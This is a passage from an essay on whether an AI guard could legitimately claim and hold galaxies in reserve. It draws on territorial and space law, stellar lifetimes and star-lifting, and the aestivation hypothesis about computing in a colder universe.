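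The third dispute was over Eastern Greenland. In 1931 Norway proclaimed that it was occupying part of the east coast, which it considered ownerless. Denmark claimed the whole of Greenland, although most of its settlements were on the west coast. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's World Court, ruled for Denmark in 1933. It held that a state claiming sovereignty through continued authority had to show an intention to act as sovereign and some actual exercise of that authority. Denmark relied on laws, trading concessions and treaties that covered Greenland. The court observed that tribunals had often accepted very little activity as sufficient when the other state could not show a better claim, especially in thinly populated or unsettled areas.

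The amount of activity a state needs therefore depends on the competition. At Clipperton, with no rival and no inhabitants, a ship and a newspaper notice were enough, but a sighting nearly four centuries earlier was not enough against a rival who had governed the territory. A reserve with a permanent guard would have a stronger claim than France had at Clipperton. But a single machine beside one star doesn't have the rest of the galaxy at its disposal, in the way that a single ship could dominate a small atoll. Until a probe arrives, its owner has at most something like Spain's inchoate title, and a faster probe could get there first.

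Clipperton is only a limited guide here, because France and Mexico had both agreed to accept the king's decision and both accepted the general rules he applied. His award shows how lenient a judge may be with an idle owner, but a reserve may face rivals who have never agreed to accept a judge's decision.

### Four ways of keeping resources unused

Under the Palmas ruling, a state that would like to leave land alone has a reason to send people there anyway, because its claim could otherwise lapse. Governments dealt with this problem in Antarctica through the Antarctic Treaty, which twelve states signed in 1959. Seven states claim parts of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and the United Kingdom overlap. Under Article IV, no party gives up its claim by joining the treaty, and no party has to recognise anyone else's. Nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one while the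 treaty is in force. Nothing anyone does during that time counts for or against a claim, so a claimant does not weaken its claim by staying away.

The treaty is still in force, with more than 50 parties, and the claimants have not fought over the continent since it took effect. A separate protocol has banned mining there since 1998, and from 2048 any state with voting rights can call a conference to review it. The arrangement doesn't stop all use, since scientists, tourists and fishing fleets still visit the region. States have also hedged against the possibility that acts on the continent might one day support a claim. In 1978, for example, Argentina arranged for a child to be born at one of its bases. Nobody knows how well the agreement would survive if mining in Antarctica became highly profitable.

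Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, in force since 1967, goes further than freezing claims. It bars states from appropriating outer space or any celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. A state therefore can't gain title to an asteroid by working on it or by making a declaration like the one at Clipperton. The treaty also guarantees all states free access to every area of celestial bodies. A government that sent a guard to keep everyone else out of a galaxy would probably be in breach even if the guard touched nothing. The law allows states to use space but not to exclude each other from it, so a reserve that keeps others out is no more lawful for leaving its resources unused.

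The treaty is less clear about companies because, as Bennett points out in *Property Rights in a Vacuum* (2021), it doesn't say whether the ban covers private owners. The United States took this as permission, and in 2015 passed a law that lets its citizens own and sell the resources they extract. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles that NASA drafted in 2020 and more than 50 countries have now signed, are based on the same reading. Critics reply that private owners need a state to grant them property rights, and that a state can't grant rights it isn't allowed to hold. In any case, the treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, so a private guard would not escape the treaty entirely.

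More than 110 states have joined the treaty, and none has successfully claimed a celestial body. When several equatorial countries claimed the stretches of orbit above them in 1976, other states ignored them. It is hard to say how much of this restraint comes from the law. Widgerow (2011), in *Boldly Going Where No Realtor Has Gone Before*, argues that the treaties stifle development because firms won't take expensive risks without secure rights. But the history he recounts suggests a simpler explanation for the lack of activity. Governments lost interest and cut budgets after the race to the Moon, while private companies kept investing under the same treaties. Article II has not yet been tested by a state that could cheaply take a valuable part of space and wanted to keep it.

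The law of the deep seabed sets resources aside for claimants who aren't ready to use them. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the International Seabed Authority control over the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. In the basic procedure, a would-be miner applies for an area big enough for two mines, splits it into two parts of equal estimated value, and hands over its survey data for both. The Authority then chooses one part to reserve for developing countries or for its own mining body, the Enterprise. Since the applicant doesn't know which part it will get, it has no reason to make one worse than the other.

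The reservation can expire. Under a 1994 agreement, if the Enterprise hasn't applied to work a reserved area within 15 years, the company that contributed the area may apply for it, provided the company offers the Enterprise a partnership. The 15 years start when the Authority reserves the area or when the Enterprise begins to operate independently, whichever is later.

The division has worked as designed, but others have received part of the benefit. Nauru and Tonga have sponsored exploration in reserved areas, but a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, has the capital and does the work through subsidiaries. Nobody had begun commercial mining on the international seabed by the end of 2025. That year the company applied to the United States, which has never joined the convention, for permission to mine. The Authority can keep an area for latecomers only if everyone able to mine it accepts the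 Authority's rules.

On public land in the United States, people who want to pay to leave resources unused often can't. A grazing permit usually requires the holder to graze animals, and the holder of an oil lease is expected to develop it. In 2016 the writer Terry Tempest Williams bid for oil and gas leases in Utah, and the government refused to issue them after she announced that she would leave the oil in the ground. Bryan Leonard and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2021 that such "use it or lose it" rules favour extraction even when conservationists would pay more, and leave conservationists to rely on lawsuits and lobbying. They proposed "nonuse rights", which would let people acquire a resource in order to leave it unused.

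There are precedents for valid claims without use. Many western US states now let people hold water rights in order to leave the water in the river, which older rules would have treated as waste. Opponents of such claims worry about lost jobs and royalties, and about buyers who hoard. The federal Bureau of Land Management, which runs much of the country's public land, introduced leases in 2024 for restoring land and for offsetting damage elsewhere, but in 2025 it proposed to repeal the rule that created them.

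Nonuse rights answer Vattel's objection by treating conservation as a legitimate purpose in itself. This only partly helps a reserve, because a conservationist wants the oil to stay where it is, while the holder of a reserve wants to keep the option of using everything later. In that respect the holder looks more like the speculators that development requirements are meant to stop, who keep an oil lease idle until the price rises.

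### Without a court or anyone's consent

The four arrangements all depend on an authority or an agreement. The Antarctic freeze works because the parties have promised to disregard one another's activities. A claimant acting alone can promise only that its own guard's work will never count as grounds for a larger claim, and it can't stop a newcomer's settlement from counting. Nonuse rights carry over least well, because an unclaimed galaxy has no public owner to grant the lease and be paid for it.

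The rules on taking possession are easier to apply in space, because a guard can be present and announce its presence without anyone's help. Announcing a claim from Earth would be nearly useless, because an unknown civilization may be out of range of the signal or may have launched its own probes long before the signal arrives. A beacon in the reserve would at least reach anyone who came. A notice in a Honolulu newspaper was enough for France, but the king of Italy was judging between two states that shared a legal tradition. An unknown civilization might not recognise a beacon as a claim, or might not accept that arriving first gives anyone a right.

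A claimant could also copy the seabed rule and leave part of what it can reach for others. It could divide the galaxies into two groups that it considered equally valuable and claim one at random, so that it couldn't keep the best for itself. It could also publish its surveys of the other group, as seabed applicants must. This would largely meet Locke's condition, although half might still be too much if many latecomers arrived. On the seabed, the Authority can stop other miners from mining the reserved part, but unguarded galaxies would be open to whoever arrived next, including someone with no intention of sharing.

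Setting an expiry date would also be harder. Fifteen years may be fair to a mining body whose founders know about the deadline, but no date is obviously fair to a civilization that nobody has detected. The expansion of the universe does set one natural limit, because eventually no outsider will be able to reach a given galaxy, and keeping a share of it for outsiders would then benefit no one.

Huber's link between excluding others and protecting their rights also holds without a court. A guard that keeps everyone else out of a region becomes the only one able to stop harm there, for example to living things that arise on a planet inside it. Taking this seriously would extend the guard's mandate beyond watching the border.

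A claim of this kind would be provisional in Kant's sense. The holder would be present, would have announced itself and limited its share, and would be prepared to let a common tribunal revise the claim if others appeared. It seems reasonable to ask a stranger to respect such a claim, though nothing guarantees that the stranger will. A claim to everything within reach, held until humans alone decide what to do with it, is much harder to defend on any of the three philosophers' accounts.

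The case is different for rivals on Earth, who provide much of the reason to hurry. Kant lets people claim things alone when they don't yet share a legal order with their neighbours. States already share part of one, and through the Outer Space Treaty they have agreed not to appropriate space. A country whose AI launched first and shut everyone else out could not justify this by saying there was nobody to ask. It would need the others' agreement, or a strong reason to think that waiting for it would lose the galaxies altogether. Galaxies recede too slowly to provide such a reason.

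## Whether resources keep if nobody touches them

Stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone collects the light. If a guard kept every rival out of a galaxy for ten billion years and used nothing itself, all the Sun-like stars present at the start would have burned out by the time it handed the galaxy over. How much the new owners would lose depends on what they can do with matter and how long they took to decide.

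Small stars keep their fuel much longer than large ones. In *A Dying Universe*, Adams and Laughlin calculate that a star with a tenth of the Sun's mass lasts about ten trillion years, against ten billion for the Sun. One reason is that the gas in very light stars mixes throughout, so all their hydrogen eventually reaches the core and burns. In the Sun, most of the hydrogen stays outside the core. Objects with less than about 8% of the Sun's mass, called brown dwarfs, never get hot enough to burn ordinary hydrogen, so they keep it even if nobody intervenes. Small stars are by far the most common, and about 80% of all the stars that ever formed have hardly aged.

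### What an untouched galaxy loses

Sandberg and colleagues estimated what a civilization would lose if it lay dormant and left its galaxies alone. The table combines their estimates with timescales from Adams and Laughlin.

| Loss | Size | Timescale |
|---|---|---|
| Starlight | About 0.07% of a star's mass | 10 billion years for a Sun-like star, trillions for the lightest |
| Black holes | About 2.5% of the mass that goes into new stars | A few million years after each heavy star forms, for as long as stars form |
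| Galactic winds | Perhaps under 4% in large galaxies, more in small ones | Mostly during bursts of star formation |
| Galaxy collisions | Uncertain amounts of gas and stars | Billions of years; our Local Group merges within 100 billion to a trillion |
| Galactic evaporation | Most of the stars | About 10¹⁹ years |

Matter that falls into a black hole is permanently lost as matter, although a civilization might still extract energy from the black hole. Winds also carry gas out of galaxies. A burst of star formation can drive up to a million solar masses of gas out of a dwarf galaxy, and up to ten billion out of the most violent starburst galaxies. Large galaxies keep most of their gas because of the gravity of their dark matter, and gas falling in may more than replace what escapes.

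Ordinary star formation stops when the gas runs out. At today's rate, a typical disc galaxy would use up its gas in 5 to 15 billion years, but the rate falls as the gas thins, and dying stars return some gas to the galaxy. Adams and Laughlin estimate that ordinary star formation will end between one trillion and 100 trillion years from now, at about the time the last small stars fade.

Galactic evaporation comes far later. Stars that pass near each other exchange energy, and occasionally one gains enough speed to escape the galaxy. Over about 10¹⁹ years, most of the stars leave and the rest fall into the central black hole. (Sandberg and colleagues also use this figure, though they give 10¹⁶ elsewhere in the same paper.) This is too slow to matter for a decision planned within a million or even a billion years.

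### One Sun-like star on two accounts

The figure for starlight is small because it counts mass. Ten billion years is about 3.16 × 10¹⁷ seconds, so over that time the Sun radiates

3.8 × 10²⁶ W × 3.16 × 10¹⁷ s ≈ 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ J.

Dividing the energy released by the square of the speed of light, 9 × 10¹⁶ joules per kilogram, gives a loss of 1.3 × 10²⁷ kilograms, or 0.07% of the Sun's mass of 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms. Anyone who could turn any kind of matter entirely into energy would still have 99.93% of the stock.

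This calculation leaves out the star's final red giant phase, when it shines far more brightly, but including it can't change the answer much. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7% of the hydrogen's mass, and hydrogen makes up about 70% of a young Sun-like star. Even a star that fused all its hydrogen would lose only about half a percent of its mass this way.

Now suppose that the later owners can get energy from matter only by fusing hydrogen. Each kilogram yields 0.007 × 9 × 10¹⁶ ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁴ joules, so to radiate 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules the star must have burned

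1.2 × 10⁴⁴ J ÷ 6.3 × 10¹⁴ J/kg ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁹ kg.

The Sun started with about 1.4 × 10³⁰ kilograms of hydrogen, and 14% of that is gone. Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, simulated the Sun's future and found that about three billion years after its core runs out of hydrogen, it will be a white dwarf with 54% of its present mass. A white dwarf contains almost no hydrogen, so the Sun will have burned roughly 54% of its original supply and blown the other 46% into space.

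If the star is valued as fuel, waiting 12 or 13 billion years destroys about half of its value and scatters the rest. Some of the scattered gas will end up in new stars. People who could only collect starlight would be even worse off, since they would have missed nearly all of it. The scattering is also a nuisance if the star is valued for its mass, because someone would have to gather the gas before converting it.

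The two accounts hardly differ for short waits. In a million years the star burns about 1.9 × 10²⁵ kilograms of hydrogen, which is three times the mass of the Earth but only one part in 70,000 of the star's supply. In a billion years it burns 1.4% of that supply. Heavy stars are the exception because they burn out within a few million years.

Even a small share of a star's energy is enormous. Harry calculates that the hydrogen and helium in the solar system's giant planets could provide the Earth with artificial sunlight for about 9 quadrillion years. The Sun radiates that much energy in about four million years, and nearly all of it misses the Earth.

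How much fuel is lost by waiting also depends on which hydrogen later owners can use. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that in a large supercluster, stars hold only about 5% of the ordinary matter, while thin gas between the galaxies, which isn't burning, holds more than 90%. Later owners lose little when the stars burn out if they can collect that gas, but a great deal if they can use only matter that gravity has already gathered into stars and planets.

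Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the resource actually used up is negentropy, a measure of how far a system is from thermal equilibrium, which limits how much work the system can do. Hot starlight streaming into cold space uses up negentropy permanently. To save all of it, a holder would have to stop every uncontrolled flow of heat in the region, including starlight.

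### Taking gas off a star

Removing gas from a star to make it last longer is called star-lifting, a technique David Criswell proposed in 1985. In one version, a swarm of mirrors focuses the star's light on a small patch of its surface and heats the gas there until it escapes. Losing gas reduces the weight pressing on the core, which slows fusion.

Scoggins and Kipping (2022), in *Lazarus Stars*, calculated how quickly a civilization would have to remove gas from its star to keep the light reaching a planet constant as the star aged. For the Sun, the rate is about 2 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year, or 2% of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres. They found that the Sun would burn hydrogen in its core for an extra 10 billion years if the gas stayed inside the planet's orbit. If the gas left the system, the Sun's pull would weaken and the planet would drift outwards, so less gas would have to be removed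 and the gain would be 6 billion years.

Both gains are probably too high. Scoggins and Kipping treated the lightened Sun much like a star that had always been light, though they acknowledge that its core would contain more of the heavier elements produced by fusion. Harry simulated the core directly while removing 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms from the Sun each year. In that simulation, core burning ended 5.1 billion years from now instead of 4.7 billion, a gain of only 0.4 billion years. But the Sun stayed dimmer, which kept the Earth in the habitable zone for 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7 billion.

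The holder of a reserve cares more about how much fuel is saved than about how long the star lives. In Harry's scenario, the Sun still becomes a white dwarf after 13% of its mass is removed as gas. The white dwarf has 52% of the Sun's present mass instead of 54%, so the Sun burns nearly as much hydrogen as it would have anyway. The holder gains the removed gas, most of which the Sun would otherwise have blown away as a red giant.

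Saving most of the fuel would mean stripping the star much further. Scoggins and Kipping imagine cutting the Sun down to a red dwarf with a tenth of its mass, which would last about 5 trillion years, and then feeding the stored gas back to it over time. The Sun's full mass would supply ten such lifetimes, or 50 trillion years. They suggest starting at ten times the basic rate, which would use up to a third of the Sun's energy output. At that rate, removing nine-tenths of the Sun would take about 9 billion years, by which time an untouched Sun would already be a white dwarf. A more efficient machine could be much faster, because they assume about a hundred times the minimum energy needed to overcome the Sun's gravity. At that minimum, a tenth of the Sun's output could remove that much mass in about 300 million years.

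Storage is another difficulty, which Scoggins and Kipping describe as a massive hurdle. If more than about 8% of the Sun's mass collected in one place, it would become a star, so the holder would need to divide the material among at least a dozen bodies in stable orbits.

If the Sun were reduced to a tenth of its mass, it would give about a thousandth of its present light, and the Earth's orbit would become ten times as wide if the removed gas left the system. By Harry's figures, a swarm of mirrors that captures 1% of the Sun's output would use 0.7% of the planet Mercury and need constant steering to keep its parts from colliding. But according to *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026), a reflecting disc with its mass concentrated at the rim can in principle hold its position beside a star without any control, which a uniform disc can't do.

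### Other ways to slow the losses

A holder could also make a star last longer by stirring it. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes heating the core with a laser so that fresh hydrogen circulates into it. The star would then burn about 60% of its hydrogen instead of about 10%. It would shine for longer, but it would use up six times as much hydrogen and leave less for later.

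A holder could prevent new black holes by keeping very heavy stars from forming. Adding dust would help, because dust cools a collapsing gas cloud and makes it break up into smaller stars. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a galaxy forming one solar mass of stars a year would need about three Earth masses of added dust a year, and that its own stars produce more than a hundred times that amount of suitable material. The galaxy would lose its brightest blue stars, and probably some of the supernovae that spread oxygen and other heavy elements.

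Holding back galactic winds does not seem worthwhile. Sandberg and colleagues consider enclosing a galaxy the size of the Milky Way in a graphene balloon with a mass of 1.8 million Suns. The balloon would save only about 18 million solar masses of gas, while getting the carbon to build it might require mining 400 million solar masses of stars or gas.

A holder could keep galaxies from colliding by throwing out stars at high speed, as a rocket throws out exhaust. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that this would take about 10% of a galaxy's total mass if the stars leave at 1,000 kilometres per second. But more than 95% of the mass is dark matter, so a holder who could throw out only ordinary matter would use up practically all of it. They estimate 3.5% even if the holder can turn matter entirely into a beam of light. But the rocket equation they use gives about 0.1% for that case, which is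 much less than the galaxy's ordinary matter. Preventing collisions may therefore be more worthwhile for a holder with that technology than they conclude.

*Life Versus Dark Energy* (Hooper, 2018) proposes moving stars before the expansion of space carries them out of reach. A civilization would enclose each star in collectors and use its light to propel it towards home, though Hooper leaves open how the engine would work. A star like the Sun could reach about 1.2% of light speed after a billion years if all its energy output went into moving it. Heavier stars would mostly burn out on the way, and those with less than a fifth of the Sun's mass would usually give off too little light to make the trip. Hooper estimates that with this method, there could be several thousand times as much starlight available near home in 30 billion years as there would be without it.

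Hooper's plan would take apart the galaxies within about 200 million light years and use the stars' light to power the journey. Moving matter over the largest distances takes even more energy. Sandberg and colleagues calculated that if matter were brought home from the whole reachable region, only 7.7% would arrive, with the rest used up as propellant. Loeb (2018), in *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future*, suggests moving the civilization instead. It could travel to a rich cluster of galaxies, which gravity already holds together, and go from star to star there for up to ten trillion years. This would require no large engineering works, but the civilization would give up everything outside the cluster.

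### What a mandate has to specify

A mandate to keep a region available must specify whether the guard should leave the region alone or alter it to preserve its resources. Either policy removes some options for the people who decide later.

If the guard leaves everything alone, the heavy stars burn out first, within a few million years, and people can no longer decide what to do with them. After about ten billion years, people who depend on fusion can no longer live off the Sun-like stars that were shining when the guard arrived. They could still use small stars for trillions of years, and brown dwarfs for much longer. Throughout that time they could also decide to let the galaxies run their natural course, or to let any life on the galaxies' planets develop undisturbed.

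Altering the region saves more fuel but rules out those last two choices. Even if the guard later returns gas to a star, it can't bring back a biosphere that froze in the meantime.

Sun-like stars use up their hydrogen slowly, which is a reason to leave them alone at first. A guard that waits can still begin star-lifting later, and each million years of delay uses up one part in 70,000 of such a star's hydrogen. That delay would be too long for the heaviest stars, but the guard's mandate could treat them separately.

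A mandate could also divide the region, leaving most galaxies as they are and letting the guard alter only a few in case later generations need the fuel. Bennett and colleagues imagine the opposite proportions, with a civilization that stores most matter in inert form but keeps a few stars and supernovae going as "a grand public art project".

An instruction to "preserve the resources" would leave the AI to choose between letting stars burn and taking them apart. It would let them burn if it measured resources by mass, but would eventually take them apart if it measured resources by fuel. Choosing a measure would require it to judge what the resources are for, which humans were supposed to decide. The people who write the mandate could instead set a default. For example, the AI could leave every star alone for 100 million years, then start star-lifting in a tenth of the galaxies unless it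 hears otherwise. Humans could not change that default later in the most distant galaxies, because later messages from Earth can never reach them.

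## Waiting for a colder universe: the aestivation argument and its critics

A reserve sits idle because humans haven't yet decided what to do with it. Sandberg and colleagues gave another reason for holding galaxies without using them: computing will take far less energy once the universe is colder. They use the term "aestivation" for lying dormant until then, after animals that sleep through a hot summer.

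If the argument works, an AI that left its galaxies alone for a trillion years would make them vastly more valuable for computation. Bennett and colleagues reply that such an AI would gain nothing by staying idle now.

### Why nobody has seen any aliens

Sandberg and colleagues arrived at the idea by asking what the best possible future for a civilization would be, then noticed that it might answer the Fermi question of why we see no sign of aliens in such a large and old universe. Sending probes to other galaxies seems to require few resources, and a civilization with a billion years' lead on us could already have taken over the local supercluster. Perhaps one did and is now dormant.

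The idea of sleeping to save energy is older than the aestivation argument. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson asked whether living things with a finite store of energy could go on thinking forever in an expanding universe. They could save energy by thinking more slowly at lower temperatures, but eventually they would produce heat faster than they could radiate it. Dyson suggested that they hibernate between spells of activity and keep shedding heat while they slept. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman criticised this strategy in 2000. They argued, among other things, that in some expanding universes an object receives only a finite number of photons from the background radiation, and so eventually loses thermal contact with it.

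The aestivation hypothesis rests on six assumptions:

1. Some civilizations mature much earlier than ours.
2. They can expand over large volumes and gain power over what is there.
3. They have solved their coordination problems.
4. They can keep control of their territory against other civilizations.
5. At least some mature civilizations aestivate.
6. Aestivation is largely invisible.

If either of the first two is false, the sky is quiet for some other reason, such as a lack of older civilizations or the difficulty of interstellar travel. The third matters because one impatient faction could start using the galaxies early and reveal everyone's presence. The paper therefore treats each civilization as a singleton, Bostrom's term for a system whose highest level of decision-making can settle its internal disputes. The hypothesis doesn't require every species to be patient, because monitors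 left by dormant civilizations could stop younger ones from launching self-replicating probes.

The sixth assumption is the hardest to defend. A civilization saving matter for later should want to stop it from drifting away, and that work should be visible. One of the three co-authors made this objection in *Hidden universal expansion*, pointing out that automated systems should be collecting intergalactic gas and keeping stars inside their galaxies while everyone sleeps. The aestivation paper accepts part of the objection. Since astronomers see no galaxies being steered together, it concludes that any aestivators near us either have little interest in matter outside their own galaxy or supercluster, or don't mind losing contact with their distant holdings.

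Sandberg doesn't consider his own hypothesis likely, according to an article republished by Pocket. In the same article, Ćirković suggests testing the hypothesis by sending self-replicating probes to steal the dormant civilizations' property, though he admits this could be "exceptionally dangerous".

### The energy needed to erase a bit

The argument for waiting starts from Landauer's limit, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, who derived it in 1961. Anyone who erases one bit of information must release at least

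*E* = *kT* ln 2

of energy as heat, where *T* is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics. A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and after erasure it has only one, so its entropy falls by *k* ln 2. The entropy of the surroundings has to rise by at least as much, and raising the entropy of something at temperature *T* by *k* ln 2 takes *kT* ln 2 of heat.

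Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, calculates that the limit is 2.61 × 10⁻²³ joules at the sky's present temperature of 2.725 K. He compares this with a fast logic gate in 2023, which used about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per switch, or 25 million times the limit. A civilization could therefore save a great deal of energy by improving its machines before it needed to wait for a colder universe.

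Landauer's limit applies only to steps that destroy information. For example, a logic gate that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1 destroys information, because three different pairs of inputs produce a 0. In 1973 Charles Bennett, who later co-wrote the reply to the aestivation paper, showed how to compute without destroying information. A reversible computer keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards until it returns to its starting state. In principle, the computation itself needn't dissipate any energy.

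Even a reversible computer needs blank memory for its answers, and it makes errors. Heat can flip a stored bit, and so can quantum tunnelling, in which a particle passes through a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. The computer can move an error onto a spare bit, but it must erase the spare before using it again. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that any civilization that keeps computing must keep using energy to erase bits, and will eventually run out.

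### A gain of 10³⁰

A civilization can make each erasure cheaper by releasing the heat somewhere colder. The coldest place available everywhere is the sky, which is filled with the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. As space expands, this radiation cools:

*T*(*t*) = *T*₀*e*^(−*Ht*),

where *T*₀ is today's temperature and *H* is the long-run rate of expansion. At that rate, the temperature falls by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, every 17 billion years or so.

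The cooling eventually stops. In an accelerating universe, every observer is surrounded by a horizon beyond which nothing can ever reach them, and this horizon gives off extremely faint radiation of its own. Sandberg and colleagues put its temperature at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. Since the cost of an erasure is proportional to temperature, the possible gain from waiting is

2.7 K ÷ (2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K) = 10³⁰.

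The natural logarithm of 10³⁰ is about 69, so the sky takes roughly 69 × 17 billion years, or 1.2 trillion years, to cool that far. The paper's figure is 1.4 trillion. The constant horizon radiation also removes the problem Krauss and Starkman raised about losing thermal contact, because there is always some background to exchange heat with.

If waiting let a civilization erase 10³⁰ times as many bits with the same energy, it could erase about 100 times as many by later turning the Earth's entire mass into energy as it could by using all the mass-energy in the observable universe today. This is because the universe's mass-energy is only about 10²⁸ times the Earth's. In *Where are the aliens?*, a podcast interview with Sandberg for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Wiblin and Harris (2018) explain that waiting is appealing because, if computation produces conscious experience, doing twice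 as many computations is like living twice as long.

### When to stop waiting

If waiting always makes a resource more valuable, there is never a reason to use it. Sandberg and colleagues call this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". A civilization that kept waiting for this reason would keep increasing the amount of computation it could do without ever doing any.

Waiting stops helping once the universe reaches its final temperature. A joule can then erase as many bits as it ever will, and further delay only gives the stored matter time to decay. There may be reason to start sooner, because below about 10⁻⁸ K tunnelling causes more errors than heat does, so colder surroundings no longer make memory more reliable. The universe will cool to that temperature in about 270 billion years.

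Other cosmologies would change the date for waking. If dark energy eventually tore everything apart, sleepers would need to wake before then. If the cosmic horizon gave off no radiation, they could keep waiting until protons or black holes decayed, or until their own waste heat mattered more than the temperature of the sky.

Doing a little work early doesn't help either, even though a trillion years is short compared with how long the civilization might last. A joule used 17 billion years before the sky reaches its final temperature yields only about 37% of the computation it would yield once the sky gets there, and a joule used today yields almost nothing by comparison, so a civilization that wants the largest total would save all its energy until then.

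A civilization that lives inside computers can also pause itself, so that the trillion years seem to its members to pass in an instant. The paper argues that even someone who cares less about the future than the present might accept the wait, if the risk of being destroyed while paused is small. But every member has to agree to the pause, or someone has to enforce it on those who don't.

### Heat from the sleepers' own computers

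The figure of 10³⁰ assumes that a computer can run at the temperature of the sky. In practice, it will warm itself. If a civilization spreads its computers through a sphere of radius *r* and uses power *P*, its temperature is given by

*T*⁴ = *P* ÷ (4π*r*²σ) + *T*₁⁴,

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates a surface's temperature to the heat it radiates, and *T*₁ is the final temperature of the sky. For a supercluster with a radius of about 160 million light years, a total power of one watt would keep the civilization at 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ K. That is 10¹⁹ times hotter than the sky.

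A civilization can therefore erase more bits with the same energy by working slowly. When its own heat dominates, its temperature rises with the fourth root of its power, so using energy 10,000 times more slowly yields ten times as many erasures. Sandberg and colleagues give three examples for a civilization that converts the ordinary matter of a supercluster into energy. The last column compares each with erasing bits at the temperature of today's sky.

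| Example | Temperature | Duration | Erasures | Gain over today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish before protons decay | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | 10³³ years | 10⁸⁰ (should be about 10⁹⁰) | 360,000 |
| Respect the limits of matter | 10⁻⁸ K | 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years | 10⁹³ | 270 million |
| Run as cold as possible | About 10⁻³⁰ K | About 10¹³² years | 10¹¹⁵ | About 10³⁰ |

The figure of 10⁸⁰ appears to be an error. The power and duration in that example amount to about 1.8 × 10⁶² joules, enough for nearly 10⁸⁵ erasures even at today's temperature. At 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K, Landauer's limit gives 2.5 × 10⁹⁰ erasures.

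Only the last example achieves the full gain, and it is hard to take seriously as a way of life. At that temperature, the civilization needs about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit. The paper calls the middle example more realistic, and there the gain from waiting is a few hundred million. If protons decay after about 10³³ years, as the first example assumes, the other two civilizations would lose their matter long before they finished. (Nobody has yet seen a proton decay.)

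A gain of 360,000 would still be worth a long wait to someone who cares only about the total. But it is much closer to the gain a civilization could get by improving its hardware, and it makes the case for waiting more sensitive to the risk of losing everything in the meantime.

### Entropy doesn't have to go into the sky

Bennett and colleagues accept Landauer's limit. They reject the assumption that waste entropy has to go into the sky.

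To find out what makes waiting look worthwhile, they built a toy model in which waiting does help. The model has four parts. A memory tape slowly fills with random bits as a computer corrects its errors. A store supplies energy as useful work but can't absorb appreciable entropy. A heat bath of unlimited size, which represents the sky, gets colder over time. A machine uses work from the store to pump entropy off the tape and into the bath.

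Erasing *N* bits removes *Nk* ln 2 of entropy from the tape. The store can't take it, so it must go into the bath, which requires *NkT* ln 2 of energy. A store that holds energy *W* can therefore pay for

*N* = *W* ÷ (*kT* ln 2)

erasures. If the bath cools to half its temperature, the same store pays for twice as many. This reproduces the conclusion of the aestivation paper.

The trouble is the store. The universe contains enormous amounts of matter that is not in equilibrium, such as hot stars beside cold planets and gas, and matter like that can absorb entropy as well as supply energy. What an eraser really uses up is negentropy, the gap between a system's present entropy *S* and the most it could have with the same energy, *S*ₘₐₓ. The number of bits the system can erase is

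*N* = (*S*ₘₐₓ − *S*) ÷ (*k* ln 2).

One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error. The temperature of the sky doesn't appear in the formula.

If two blocks start at 400 K and 200 K, and each needs one joule to warm by one degree, an ideal heat engine between them can power the erasure of bits and put the waste heat into the cooler block. The engine stops when both blocks reach 300 K. Their combined entropy has then risen by ln(300² ÷ (400 × 200)), or 0.118 joules per kelvin, which is enough to erase 1.2 × 10²² bits. This number is the same whether the sky is at 3 K or 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K.

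These early erasures don't reduce the total that the blocks can ever supply. The blocks still hold all 600 joules they started with and can release that energy as heat once the sky is cold. Their later yield falls only by the 1.2 × 10²² erasures already made. An owner who brings the blocks to the same temperature now and waits to use the rest gets exactly as many erasures in total as an owner who leaves them untouched for a trillion years and then uses everything at once, but gets some of them earlier.

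### What waiting can still gain

Once everything a civilization controls has reached the same temperature, it can exploit only the temperature difference between its matter and the sky. Waiting can then bring a gain, which Bennett and colleagues calculate.

Suppose a reservoir has a constant heat capacity *C* and temperature *T*ᵣ, and the sky has temperature *T*. When the reservoir gives up a small amount of heat d*Q*, an ideal engine turns a share of 1 − *T*/*T*ᵣ into work and passes the rest to the sky. Adding up the work as the reservoir cools to *T*, and dividing by *kT* ln 2, gives

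*N* = (*C* ÷ *k* ln 2) × (*T*ᵣ/*T* − 1 − ln(*T*ᵣ/*T*)).

For a reservoir at 300 K with a heat capacity of one joule per kelvin, *C* ÷ *k* ln 2 is about 1.04 × 10²³. Against a sky at 3 K, the second bracket is 100 − 1 − 4.6 = 94.4, so the reservoir can erase about 10²⁵ bits. Against the final temperature of 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, the bracket is about 1.1 × 10³² and the number of bits is about 10⁵⁵. The ratio between the two is 1.2 × 10³⁰. (Real materials lose heat capacity as they cool, but the gain would still be roughly in proportion to 1/*T*.)

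A greedy civilization that exploits every temperature difference as soon as it appears would miss nearly all of this. It gets the first 10²⁵ erasures at once and brings its reservoir down to 3 K. If the sky then cools by 1%, the next round adds only about 0.00005 to the bracket. Smaller steps yield even less in total, because halving the step doubles the number of rounds but quarters the yield of each. In the limit of continuous use, the later rounds add nothing. At this stage, waiting therefore yields 10³⁰ times as many erasures.

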